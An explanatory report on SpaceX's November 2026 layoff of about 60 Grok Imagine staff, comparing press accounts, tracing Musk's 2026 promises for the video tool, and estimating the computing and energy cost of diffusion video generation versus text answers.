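# SpaceX's November 2026 layoffs on the Grok Imagine team

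## What SpaceX cut in November 2026 and how it is known

In November 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its AI tool for generating images and short videos. A few employees stayed on to keep the tool running. Most public information about the decision comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and the reports differ on how many people left and how much of its other AI work SpaceX cut at the same time.

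### Grok Imagine and its owner

Grok Imagine makes pictures and short video clips from written descriptions, and it can also animate still pictures. Both it and the Grok chatbot came from xAI, an AI company that Musk founded in 2023 and ran separately from SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*. A reorganisation that month made the Imagine team one of xAI's four main divisions.

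The group has changed its name twice since then, to SpaceXAI after the purchase and to SpaceX Super Intelligence by November. Some outlets shorten the latest name to SpaceXSI. The press still uses the older names, sometimes mixing names in one article, so readers can easily mistake one group for two or three. SpaceX Super Intelligence is also the name of a segment in SpaceX's financial reports, which includes the social network X, the coding tool Cursor and the rental of chips to other companies, as well as the people who build Grok. The segment's revenue is therefore a poor measure of what Grok or Grok Imagine earns.

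The group had been losing people well before November. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, written when the group was still called SpaceXAI, counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on the Grok models and left since the February purchase. Some had resigned, and SpaceX had fired or laid off others. Wayt also relied on several unnamed people. Those exits were spread over months and across the whole Grok effort, whereas the November layoffs removed a similar number of people from a single product in about a week. The earlier turnover also makes statements about "the team" uncertain, since nobody outside the company knows how large the Imagine group was in February or how many of its original members were still there in the autumn.

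### Chips, training and serving

Most explanations of the layoffs involve chips. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game graphics, but they also suit AI models, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. SpaceX's first large AI data centre, Colossus, near Memphis, Tennessee, holds more than 220,000 GPUs, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Companies also measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, and SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity running at the end of the third quarter.

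Teams inside the company compete for GPU time. An hour a GPU spends making videos can't also go to answering chatbot questions, building a coding model or earning rent from another AI company, so even a company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs has to decide how to divide them.

That time goes to two kinds of work, training and serving. Training creates the model. Software runs huge numbers of examples through it (for a video model, clips paired with descriptions) and, after each batch, adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output a little closer to the examples. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and engineers usually run many smaller experiments before they commit to one. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. A single request takes almost no computing compared with a training run, but the total rises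 with the number of users and how much each of them requests.

If nobody is building the next version of Grok Imagine, the experiments and training runs for that version stop, and their GPUs become free for something else. But serving users still takes computing power as long as the tool remains open, and the amount depends on how many videos people make, not on the size of the staff. So the headcount alone can't show how much computing power SpaceX saved. That would depend on how the team's GPU time was divided between training and serving, and on whether SpaceX also limited what users could generate.

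### Three accounts of the layoffs

The Information, a subscription technology news site, published the first account on 13 November. Citing people familiar with the situation, *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that SpaceX's AI group had cut most of the team behind Grok Imagine, and that around 60 people who worked on the tool had lost their jobs in the previous week.

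Chinese news sites carried short summaries the same evening. Jiemian (界面) reported in *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) that SpaceX kept only a few employees to run the product. The tool was still open to users, but its future was uncertain without a dedicated development team. Citing people familiar with the matter, Jiemian also reported that the company was now prioritizing AI coding tools and Grok Bot, its autonomous agent product (an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself).

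Two more summaries appeared within minutes of each other that evening. One is TMTPost's (钛媒体) *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. The other is Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工 仅留少数人员维持产品* (2026), supplied by the financial news agency Cailian Press. The headlines are identical except for a comma, and the opening sentences match almost word for word. None of the Chinese summaries names the report it draws on. The figure of 60, the timing and the reference to people familiar with the matter all fit The Information's story, so it is safest to count the whole group as one account.

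The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported a larger cut, in which SpaceX laid off the entire multimodal team of about 70 people. A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text, so the term can cover much more than a tool for making clips.

The New York Times then reported on 23 November that SpaceX had disbanded the 60-member Grok Imagine team. The article, which was largely about SpaceX's business of renting chips to its rivals, cited four people and a memo by Mike Nicolls, the president of the AI unit. Faisal, retelling the article a day later, added that a "skeleton crew" remained to maintain the product, but gave no source for that detail.

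The memo distinguishes this account from the others because it comes from the head of the unit and doesn't depend on what one employee happened to see or remember. It is good evidence that management made a deliberate decision about the team, but much weaker evidence of motive, because an executive writing to staff about a layoff gives the reason management wants them to hear. The memo may omit the alternatives, how much computing power was at stake and who pressed for the decision.

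The Information and the Times published their reports ten days apart, each citing its own sources, and they agree on the product and the rough number. Two reports are better evidence than one, but it is hard to judge from outside how far they support each other. The same people may have spoken to both outlets, and the later reporters had surely seen the earlier story.

### Which differences matter

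The figures of 60 and 70 may differ only because the sources counted different things. The Information reported that 60 people lost their jobs, while the Times gave 60 as the size of the team. If the Imagine group had about 70 members and SpaceX laid off about 60 of them, about ten would be left, which fits the reports of a small remaining crew. QbitAI would then have been right about the team's size but wrong that everyone was laid off. It is equally plausible that one source counted contractors, or people who split their time between Grok Imagine and another project, and another source did not. All the figures are round, and the difference doesn't affect the rest of the story.

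"Most" and "all" can also be reconciled. A company can disband a team and still keep a few of its members to monitor the servers, since they no longer form a group with its own plans and budget. "Disbanded" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that people left the company or that they moved to other teams. Faisal reports that engineers from Digital Optimus, SpaceX's AI worker tool, moved to Grok's core features when the company cut that project back. For Grok Imagine, The Information reports specifically that SpaceX laid off around 60 people. Some others may have moved elsewhere inside SpaceX without being included in that count.

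The accounts that mention a remaining crew are more plausible than QbitAI's version, because a video generator that the public can still use needs somebody to fix faults and deal with misuse. In principle, though, SpaceX could have given that job to engineers from another team.

The scope of the cut matters most. If SpaceX dismissed only the people who built Grok Imagine, it gave up, or at least paused, one consumer product, but a cut to everyone who did multimodal work would also have removed the people who train its models to process images and video. An agent that operates ordinary software often has to read what is on a screen, and a coding tool is more useful if it can look at a screenshot of the page it has just built. Cutting all multimodal staff to concentrate on coding and agents would therefore weaken the products SpaceX had chosen to favour. QbitAI's account could still be true,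 since companies do cut too deep, and "multimodal team" may simply have been the internal name for the people who made Grok Imagine. But two of the three accounts describe a cut to one product, and the broader claim needs more support than it has.

### Dates and causes in the retellings

The layoffs took place in the second week of November or a few days earlier. The Information wrote on Friday, 13 November, that they happened in "the past week", and Jiemian used the same expression. TMTPost and Eastmoney wrote "last week", which in Chinese normally means the previous calendar week and would put the layoffs several days earlier, but their wording looks like a loose paraphrase.

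*Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) also retells the Times article, but with a bigger discrepancy. Kitson writes that the Imagine team ended in September, along with an "AI tutoring programme". Faisal, working from the same Times article on the same day, reports that SpaceX closed an AI companions project in September and disbanded the Imagine team in November. The November date matches The Information's, and Kitson probably merged the two events. Kitson also credits another publication, Business AM, so the article may be based on a retelling of the Times article rather than the original.

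The retellings also differ on the cause, and this difference matters more. The summaries from 13 November connect the layoffs with coding tools and Grok Bot. Jiemian says the company gave those products priority, while TMTPost says it shifted resources towards them, which is closer to claiming that the resources for one project came from the other. Neither says the new priorities caused the layoffs. The articles from 24 November connect the layoffs with money from chip rentals and with Musk's messages to staff about how the company used its chips. Faisal says only that SpaceX cut back its own AI projects as rentals grew, without saying that one caused the other. Kitson says the team ended because of a shift towards profitability.

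Both connections could be correct, since a company that earns well from renting out its GPUs has good reason to limit which of its own products use them. But someone who read only the first set of articles would conclude that SpaceX had chosen one kind of AI product over another, while someone who read only the second would conclude that it was retreating from AI products in general.

### What the company has said, and whether the tool still works

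None of these retellings quotes a public statement by SpaceX or Musk about the Grok Imagine layoffs, although Faisal reports that Musk discussed Anthropic's demand for SpaceX's computing capacity at a New York Times conference the week before the Times article appeared. The memo is an internal document that a newspaper made public, and it commits the company to much less than an announcement or a securities filing would.

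An official count could in principle come from California, where xAI had its headquarters. The state's WARN law generally requires a large employer to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site within a month, and the state publishes the notices it receives. The retellings don't mention a notice. A cut of about 60 people is only just above the threshold, so if a dozen of them worked remotely or in another state, SpaceX might not have had to file. The notice period also makes the phrase "laid off in the past week" ambiguous, because staff told in November can remain on the payroll into January.

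Jiemian described Grok Imagine as open to users on 13 November, and Faisal wrote on 24 November that a small crew was still maintaining it. Keeping a finished model online takes far fewer people than making a new one, so Grok Imagine could stay available for some time without dedicated developers while its competitors keep releasing better models.

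## Musk's March 2026 plans for Grok Imagine and what followed

On 25 March 2026, less than eight months before the layoffs, Musk wrote on X that xAI was "doubling down" on Grok Imagine. Much of what he announced that spring reached users, some of it months late, and the company kept releasing new versions until September. The large upgrade he called Imagine 2.0 never appeared as a video model.

### Versions and users before March

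xAI first released Grok Imagine in August 2025, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026). BASENOR sells accessories for Tesla cars and runs a blog that logs Musk's posts with their dates and times. Its commentary is too enthusiastic to count as evidence, but the logs are a useful record of what he wrote and when.

Musk announced version 0.9 of Grok Imagine on 6 October 2025. It synchronised sound with the picture and could make a standard-quality clip in as little as five seconds, according to Influencer Marketing Hub (2025). On 28 January 2026 xAI opened the tool to developers through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Version 1.0 followed at the start of February, with clearer audio and clips of up to 10 seconds at 720p. Developers could make 15-second clips at $4.20 per minute of video, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video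 Generator*, a DeepLearning.AI article. At its launch the model led the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, a ranking in which people compare clips without knowing which model made them.

The best-known usage figure comes from xAI, which announced with version 1.0 that users had made about 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or roughly 41 million a day, TechSpot reported. Zeeshan Patel, an early engineer on the video model, also cited millions of videos a day when he announced in January that he had left, according to Storyboard18 (2026). Both had reason to make the product look popular, and the number of videos doesn't show how many people made them, since one user can generate dozens of versions of the same scene. It is an even weaker guide to income because subscribers to X's Basic and Premium plans could use the tool at no extra charge, so many of the videos brought in no additional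 money.

### The February reorganisation

Musk reorganised xAI on 11 February, about a week after SpaceX announced the purchase. The Deep Dive lists the four new groups and their heads. Aman Madaan ran the Grok chatbot and voice products, Manuel Kroiss ran coding models and machine-learning infrastructure, and Toby Pohlen ran Macrohard, a project to automate a company's work with AI agents. Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, took charge of Imagine.

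This put video on the same level as the chatbot in the organisation chart. According to Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk Restructures xAI After Co-Founders Exit*, Musk justified the promotion by predicting that real-time video would use most of the world's AI computing power in future, and the Imagine team was supposed to lead in it. But at the same meeting he named coding as a priority and predicted that Grok's coding model would be "state of the art" within two or three months. Being one of four groups didn't guarantee Imagine an equal share of the chips, and coding already had a more urgent deadline.

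xAI was also losing the people who were supposed to carry out these plans. Half of its 12 co-founders had left by the time of the reorganisation, and at least ten engineers had announced their exits in the week before it, including Hang Gao, who had worked on Grok Imagine. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that xAI had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering over the previous year. Musk's explanation in February was that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. In March he said that xAI had not been built right and was being rebuilt. The four-group structure was only about a month old by then, and his statement meant that outsiders could no longer rely on it to predict what he would fund.

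### What Musk wrote in March

Musk posted about Grok Imagine often in March 2026, and most of the posts were demonstrations or boasts. On 5 March he wrote "Grok Imagine improves again", and eleven minutes later he posted a gold medal emoji for Grok's video tool. On 11 March he showed a 30-second clip. On 23 March he wrote "Grok Imagine gets better every week", and two days later he wrote that it had "taken gold". That last claim had some independent support, as the tool ranked first in three video categories on the comparison site DesignArena and first for animating still images on Artificial Analysis, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Takes Gold* (2026).

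Musk made fewer promises in March, and they were vaguer. On 9 March he demonstrated a week-old feature that extends a clip by using its last frame as the start of the next one. Users could chain several segments into a longer story, but the picture got worse as they added more. He said this was only version 1.0 and that version 1.5 was "a major upgrade". BASENOR's *Grok Imagine V1.5 Is Coming* (2026) notes that he gave neither a date nor a list of features.

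His best-known promise was the post of 25 March: "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic. We are doubling down." It too had no date or features, and Musk didn't say whether doubling down meant more chips, more engineers or just more publicity. His only March promise with a deadline came soon afterwards, when he wrote "Big release next week" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine*).

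Many outlets read these posts as a response to OpenAI, which had announced on 24 March that it would close its video app Sora. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) described Musk as taking advantage of the opening. The timing fits that reading, since BASENOR's *Elon* (2026) logs the "doubling down" post at 06:37 UTC on 25 March, late evening on the 24th in California. But the two sentences don't mention OpenAI or Sora, and Musk had announced version 1.5 more than two weeks before. Sora's closure probably explains the tone and timing of the post, but it can't explain the upgrade, which was already under way.

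On 30 March Musk addressed Sora directly. Replying to someone who asked why he kept investing in a kind of product that had lost OpenAI so much money, he wrote that the future of AI was "primarily video understanding and generation", and that Imagine had a "positive gross margin" and was "not a money loser". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reacts To OpenAI Shutting Down Sora* (2026), which reproduces the exchange, notes that xAI had published no revenue figures for the tool. A positive gross margin means that a product earns more than it costs to run, before research, engineering and other wider expenses, so a product with one can still lose money overall.

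The same article contains a post in which an X user other than Musk promised a major upgrade "in the first half of April".

While Musk was promoting the tool, xAI was restricting access to it. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says Next Grok Imagine Will Be Epic* reported in March that only subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's paid plan, could use it, and attributed this to surging demand. xAI then introduced a cheaper $10 plan, SuperGrok Lite, shortly after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Technology Express' *xAI Unveils $10 SuperGrok Lite as Musk Targets Sora Gap* (2026). So xAI wanted more paying users for video in late March, even though it seems to have lacked the GPUs to serve everyone who asked.

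### Releases and departures from April to September

Musk made more specific commitments on 3 April. BASENOR's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026) logs three posts by him that day. He wrote that Imagine 2.0 needed a few more weeks of training and would bring major improvements in speech, audio and the consistency of faces and details. He also announced a Pro mode for later that month, with 1080p images and video. The same day, xAI released Quality mode, with a new image model that was better at photorealism and at writing legible text inside pictures. This was probably the "big release" of the week before, since it arrived at about the right time and Kanchwala had reported that the expected update would improve image quality. However, Quality mode did little for video.

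By then Imagine may have lost its leader. TMTPost's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭*, a June article about xAI's Chinese engineers, reports that all the original co-founders except Musk had left by the end of March. It lists Zhang and Zihang Dai among the early leaders who left, and says the two had been responsible for Grok's coding product and Grok Imagine. Zhang therefore ran the new Imagine group for less than seven weeks and left either shortly before Musk's "doubling down" post or within days after it.

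In May Wayt published the count of more than 50 departures since February. Meta and Thinking Machines, a rival AI start-up, hired some of those who left. The departures were a small share of the more than 1,000 employees Musk said xAI had in February, but the people who build its models are a much smaller group and harder to replace. Imagine kept some experienced people. TMTPost names Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Ze Liu as multimodal researchers on Grok who were still there in June.

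xAI released a preview of the promised version 1.5 to developers at the start of June. The model turned a still picture into a short video and immediately ranked first for that task on Artificial Analysis, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026). The full release followed on 17 June. In its announcement, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), xAI described clearer and better-synchronised speech and more believable movement. A faster variant made a six-second clip in about 25 seconds, down from more than 40. If it was faster because it did less computation per clip, it also cost less to run.

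The full release still capped resolution at 720p. A day later, Kasanmascheff (2026), in *AI VIdeo*, called this the model's main limit, because several competitors already offered 1080p and professional video clients expect it. xAI added 1080p and the ability to make a video from text alone on 1 August, as BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Explained* (2026) reported. Developers got both features immediately, and subscribers got them over the following days.

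Image 2.0, a model for making and editing pictures, came out later in August. The Next Web's *Grok’s image tools get a professional upgrade* describes a tool that changes only the part of an image a user points at, and another that recomposes a picture for nine formats. xAI (2026) said the model ranked second in the world for both image generation and editing in the public Arena rankings, behind OpenAI's. On 5 September the company brought a video agent to its website and phone apps. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) reported that the agent used Image 2.0 to keep a story and its scenes consistent between shots. The agent appears to have been the last notable release before the layoffs.

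### Other priorities over the summer

By then, the company's attention had moved to coding and agent work, which Grok 4.5, released in July, was mainly promoted for, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August, around the time SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" (The Information, cited in Pearl, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, 2026).

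According to Faisal, SpaceX closed its AI companions project in September. That was another consumer product, which let users chat with AI characters for entertainment. The New York Times reported that Grok Imagine's share of the company's computing power had also shrunk before SpaceX disbanded the team. The team may not have lost any GPUs, because its share would fall if the company added chips and gave them all to its coding models. But each larger model usually takes more GPUs to train, so a flat allocation would have been enough to slow the team down.

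### Which promises the company kept

The table includes the posts of 3 April, because they contain most of the features and deadlines that the March posts lacked.

| Musk's announcement | Deadline | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5, a "major upgrade" (9 March) | None | Preview in early June, full release on 17 June | Delivered after about three months |
| An "epic" next release (25 March) | None | Quality mode in April or Video 1.5 in June, depending on which he meant | Unknown |
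| "Doubling down" (25 March) | None | New versions until September, then the layoffs | Reversed by November |
| "Big release next week" (late March) | Early April | Quality mode for images on 3 April | Probably delivered on time |
| Pro mode with 1080p images and video (3 April) | End of April | 1080p for Video 1.5 on 1 August | Video three months late |
| Imagine 2.0, with better speech and more consistent faces (3 April) | "A few weeks" | Better speech in Video 1.5, and an image model numbered 2.0 | Partly delivered, with no 2.0 video model |

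The last row is the hardest to judge. The improvements Musk promised for Imagine 2.0 resemble those xAI announced for Video 1.5 in June. The company may have decided that the model it was training in April didn't merit the 2.0 name and released it as 1.5. In that case, it delivered most of the upgrade a month or two late. If 2.0 was a separate and larger model, SpaceX had either dropped it or not finished it by the time of the layoffs.

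### Abandoned, or never given the means

Based on this record, SpaceX may have had a real plan for video and later abandoned it. It is also possible that "doubling down" was only a slogan and that the team never got the people or GPUs to do it.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Zhang left by the end of March, and xAI limited access to the tool in the same month. The delay to 1080p also fits a shortage of GPUs, since a 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame. But missed deadlines are weak evidence of neglect at a company run by Musk. Even BASENOR, which rarely criticises him, calls his timelines "historically optimistic".

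On balance, the dates suggest that the company abandoned the plans in the summer or autumn. Between June and September it released a leading video model, a faster variant of it, higher resolution, a new image model and a video agent, which a team without resources could hardly have done. Given how long training takes, the team must have had the GPUs for the June and August models in the spring and early summer, after Musk's promise. The September release doesn't show that the team still had enough computing power that month, because most of the work behind it was already finished. The ten weeks without a notable release before the layoffs don't settle the matter either, because the team had also gone two months between Quality mode and the preview of Video 1.5.

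An early fall in Imagine's share of computing power would be the strongest evidence for the other reading. If the share began to fall in April, Musk was promising to expand the effort while the company was already reducing it. A fall that began in July or August would fit better with a change of priorities around Grok 4.5 and the Cursor purchase.

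## The view that video generation uses too much computing power

One explanation for the layoffs is that video uses too many chips for the revenue it brings in. People who hold this view argue that the GPUs used to make a single clip could have answered thousands of chatbot questions, and that the improvements users want most, longer clips and sharper pictures, require several times as much computing power per clip. They conclude that a company that needs its GPUs elsewhere should cut video first.

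SpaceX hasn't publicly given this as its reason, but some reporting is consistent with it. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence. The New York Times also reported that Grok Imagine's share of computing power had fallen. In February, Musk predicted that video would use a huge amount of computing power and gave this as a reason to invest, but a company that can't spare the chips could see it as a reason to withdraw from video generation.

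Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), who study the energy use of AI, make the general argument more carefully. In *Measured from the feed*, they write that video is expensive enough to give providers "a brake" on growth that text and images arguably lacked, and they cite OpenAI's closure of Sora as an example. They are writing about the environment, not SpaceX's strategy, but the high cost they describe has a technical cause that would affect any company.

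### How a model makes a clip

SpaceX hasn't published Grok Imagine's design. Most video generators that researchers can examine are diffusion models, which make a video by removing noise from random data in repeated passes. One example is Wan, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its technical paper, *Wan* (2025), gives enough detail to estimate how much computation the models use. The largest version has 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

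A five-second Wan clip at 720p has 81 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is about 224 million numbers, far too many for the main model to handle directly, so a smaller network compresses the video first. It keeps the first frame separate, merges the other 80 in groups of four, and shrinks the height and width by a factor of eight. The result is a grid of 21 × 90 × 160 positions with 16 numbers at each, which is 46 times fewer numbers.

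The model then cuts this grid into tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, but here it is a block of video measuring 16 by 16 pixels across four frames. The clip has 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens.

To learn how to remove noise, the model needs examples of noisy video. During training, software takes a real clip in compressed form (x₁) and random noise (x₀) and mixes them:

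xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the finished clip at t = 1. The model receives the mixture and a description of the clip, and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. After enough examples, it can give a useful direction even for noise with no clip mixed in.

To generate a video, the software starts with pure noise, runs the model to get a direction, moves a short way along it and runs the model again. The steps have to be short because the early predictions are rough. Many clips could fit the same description, and from pure noise the best single guess is something like a blurred average of them. Wan takes about 50 steps.

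Each step normally needs two passes through the model, one with the user's description and one without it, which makes 100 passes for one clip. The software compares the two results and exaggerates the difference, which makes the video follow the description more closely. After the last step, the compression network turns the result back into pixels.

Most of the computation is for attention, in which the model compares every token with every other token to find which are relevant to each other. This is how a face can keep the same features from the first frame to the last, or a ball can stay on its path. With 75,600 tokens there are about 5.7 billion pairs, and the model compares all of them in each of its 40 layers on every pass.

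If the clip were twice as long, it would have about twice as many tokens, and the model would have to compare each of them with twice as many others. The number of comparisons would therefore quadruple.

### The cost of a five-second clip

Apart from attention, one pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For the whole clip, that is 2 × 14 billion × 75,600, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. According to the Wan paper, attention takes four operations per pair of tokens, multiplied by the number of values that represent each token (5,120 in this model) and by the number of layers (40). That is 4 × 75,600² × 5,120 × 40, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁵. One pass therefore takes nearly 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than two-thirds of them for attention, and 100 passes take nearly 7 × 10¹⁷.

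Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can in theory do 989 trillion of these operations per second. Real programs never reach that speed, because parts of the chip are always waiting for data or for other parts to finish. At 40% of the maximum, one H100 would take roughly 1,700 seconds, or almost half an hour, to generate the clip. That is about 340 GPU-seconds for each second of video (a GPU-second is one GPU working for one second).

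This estimate is close to what Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni measured in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025), where they ran the same model on a single H100 with the same resolution, number of frames and number of steps. Generation took 1,875 seconds on average, or 375 GPU-seconds per second of video, which means the chip was working at about 37% of its maximum speed. They calculated about 46% for Wan's smaller 1.3-billion-parameter version, but that is probably too high because their formula assumes 32 layers and the Wan paper gives 30.

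Adding GPUs shortens the wait without reducing the total work much. Wan's developers split single clips across several chips and found that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. Grok Imagine's speed is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power it uses. The faster variant of Video 1.5 took 25 seconds to generate a six-second clip, which is about 4 GPU-seconds per second of video if a single GPU did the work, but about 33 if SpaceX spread each clip over eight.

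The table uses the same calculation to show how the computing power needed changes with a video's length and resolution. It assumes Wan's 14-billion-parameter model, 100 passes and an H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed.

| Clip | Tokens | Pairs of tokens in each layer | GPU-seconds per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 480p | 32,760 | 1.1 billion | 90 |
| 5 seconds, 720p | 75,600 | 5.7 billion | 340 |
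| 10 seconds, 720p | 147,600 | 22 billion | 560 |
| 5 seconds, 1080p | 170,100 | 29 billion | 1,440 |

Generating a ten-second clip takes about 3.2 times as much total computing power as generating a five-second one. The increase is less than fourfold because the work on individual tokens only doubles. A 1080p clip takes about 4.2 times as much computing power as a 720p one, though it has only 2.25 times as many pixels, which may be why xAI took until August to lift Grok Imagine's 720p cap. However, companies can instead generate a clip at low resolution and enlarge it with a model that uses less computing power, and nobody outside SpaceX knows which method it uses.

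Longer videos can also be made with less computing power. If Grok Imagine's extension feature generates each segment separately, the model never compares tokens in one segment with tokens in another, so the computation required rises only in proportion to the video's length. The disadvantage is that a single frame carries very little information about what came before, which may partly explain why extended clips lose quality.

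### Compared with a text answer

A language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. A 1,000-token answer (roughly 750 English words) from a model with 32 billion parameters therefore takes 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, about one ten-thousandth of the number needed for the five-second clip. This assumes a short question, no hidden reasoning before the answer, and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, the clip would take about 3,400 times as many operations as the answer.

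Comparing text and video by counting operations can mislead, because the two use a chip differently. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Energy measurements include this inefficiency.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 AI models on Nvidia's H100s and newer B200s, using the kind of software companies run in production. Qwen 3 32B, an open language model, used 95 joules for an average conversational answer of 627 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 150 joules. Delavande and colleagues measured about 1.3 million joules for the five-second Wan clip, roughly 8,600 times as much. The two teams used different chips, so the ratio is approximate, but it is close to the ratio found by counting operations.

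Chung and colleagues also found two reasons why serving text now takes less energy while serving video does not. The first is that a language model can answer hundreds of users at once, with each read from memory serving all of them. Larger groups cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A video model gains little from grouping requests because a single clip already keeps the chip busy. The second is that newer chips help text more. At the same speed, B200s used a median of 35% less energy than H100s for language models, but only 4% less for video.

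The gap in energy use is much smaller when a language model has to reason. On difficult problems, Qwen 3 32B generated about 7,000 tokens and used 2,192 joules per answer, 23 times as much energy as in conversation. The clip uses about as much energy as 600 of these answers. This comparison is more relevant to SpaceX, which now favours coding tools and agents, because both can produce very long outputs.

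### Measurements across different models

Delavande and colleagues tested seven open video models on one H100 GPU, with 50 descriptions for each model and five measured runs per description. AnimateDiff used the least energy, 0.14 watt-hours for a clip of 16 small frames. The large Wan model used the most, 415 watt-hours per clip, or nearly 3,000 times as much. The GPU used about 360 of those watt-hours (1.3 million joules), and the processor and memory used the rest. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so one clip from the large Wan model took about as much energy as charging 28 phones.

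They also tested whether energy use grows as the theory predicts by changing the number of frames, the resolution and the number of steps one at a time on the smaller Wan model. The predicted energy was off by an average of 6.6% when they changed the number of frames and 11.6% when they changed the resolution. The theory also predicts that halving the number of steps halves the energy, and the error there was only 1.9%. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only for one family of models on one type of chip.

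Chung and colleagues found that video models used between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules per video at their default settings. HunyuanVideo used the most because it generates 129 frames at 720p. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, mostly because its default resolution was higher.

The review *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) cites a widely repeated figure of 3.4 million joules, or around 940 watt-hours, for a five-second clip from CogVideoX. That is about 700 times the energy used to generate a high-quality image. Delavande and colleagues measured only 22 watt-hours of GPU energy for CogVideoX-5B, which made 49 frames at 480p. The name CogVideoX covers several models and settings, so a figure for "an AI video" means little without the resolution, the number of frames and the number of steps.

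### Ways to make video cheaper

The main objection to this view is that these measurements come from research models run in the simplest possible way. A company with millions of users has a strong incentive to use less computing power, and engineers know several ways to do so.

Distillation is the most effective method. Engineers train a second model, the student, to reach the original model's result in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The student can also learn the effect of the user's description directly, so it needs only one pass per step instead of two. With four passes instead of 100, the five-second clip would take about 70 seconds on an H100, or 14 GPU-seconds per second of video. Distillation doesn't speed up compressing the clip's description or turning the result back into pixels, so those stages would add a little to the total.

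Other methods reduce the computing time of each pass. Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens, because most pairs of tokens in a video are barely related. Lower precision stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which lets the chip do more operations per second. Caching saves intermediate results and reuses them in later steps, where recomputing them would give almost the same values.

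*TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined distillation, sparse attention and lower precision to cut the time for a five-second 720p clip on the large Wan model from 4,767 seconds to 24. It used three steps and skipped 90% of the comparisons in attention. Distillation alone made generation about 33 times faster. Faster attention added a further factor of 3.5, and using 8-bit numbers in the rest of the model added a factor of only about 1.14.

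However, a speed-up of 200 times is more than SpaceX could expect. Zhang and colleagues used an RTX 5090, a gaming card with too little memory to run the original model normally, so their starting point was unusually slow. They write that the gain was smaller on an H100. The model card for *FastWan2.1 T2V 14B Diffusers* is a better guide. It gives a speed-up of up to 70 times at 720p on one H100, using a similar combination of three-step distillation and sparse attention. A 70-fold speed-up would cut the 1,875 seconds that Delavande and colleagues measured to about 27 seconds, or a little over 5 GPU-seconds per second of video.

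The effect of these methods on quality is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that TurboDiffusion maintains video quality, but their evidence is a set of side-by-side examples. Readers can't tell from these how the faster model handles unusual requests, or whether its results vary as much as the original model's. Zhang and colleagues recommend four steps for the best results but used three in their timings.

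*Adaptive Spectral Feature Forecasting for Diffusion Sampling Acceleration* (2026) introduces Spectrum, a caching method that predicts the model's intermediate results for most steps instead of calculating them. Spectrum made video generation up to 4.67 times faster with almost no change in automatic quality scores. But on the large Wan model, using 10 passes, the frames differed noticeably from those of the full 50-step version. Their similarity score was 21.24 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9% of the brightness range at each pixel. A rival method, TaylorSeer, scored 17.24 and produced visible faults. Spectrum therefore makes a different clip that seems about as good, which is fine for most users but could annoy someone who wants to reproduce an exact shot.

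Methods that stay very close to the original output save much less. Wan's developers made the model 1.62 times faster by choosing which steps to cache so that quality didn't suffer. Using 8-bit numbers for attention made it another 1.27 times faster, but they had to design a mixture of number formats because the standard 8-bit version made the videos significantly worse.

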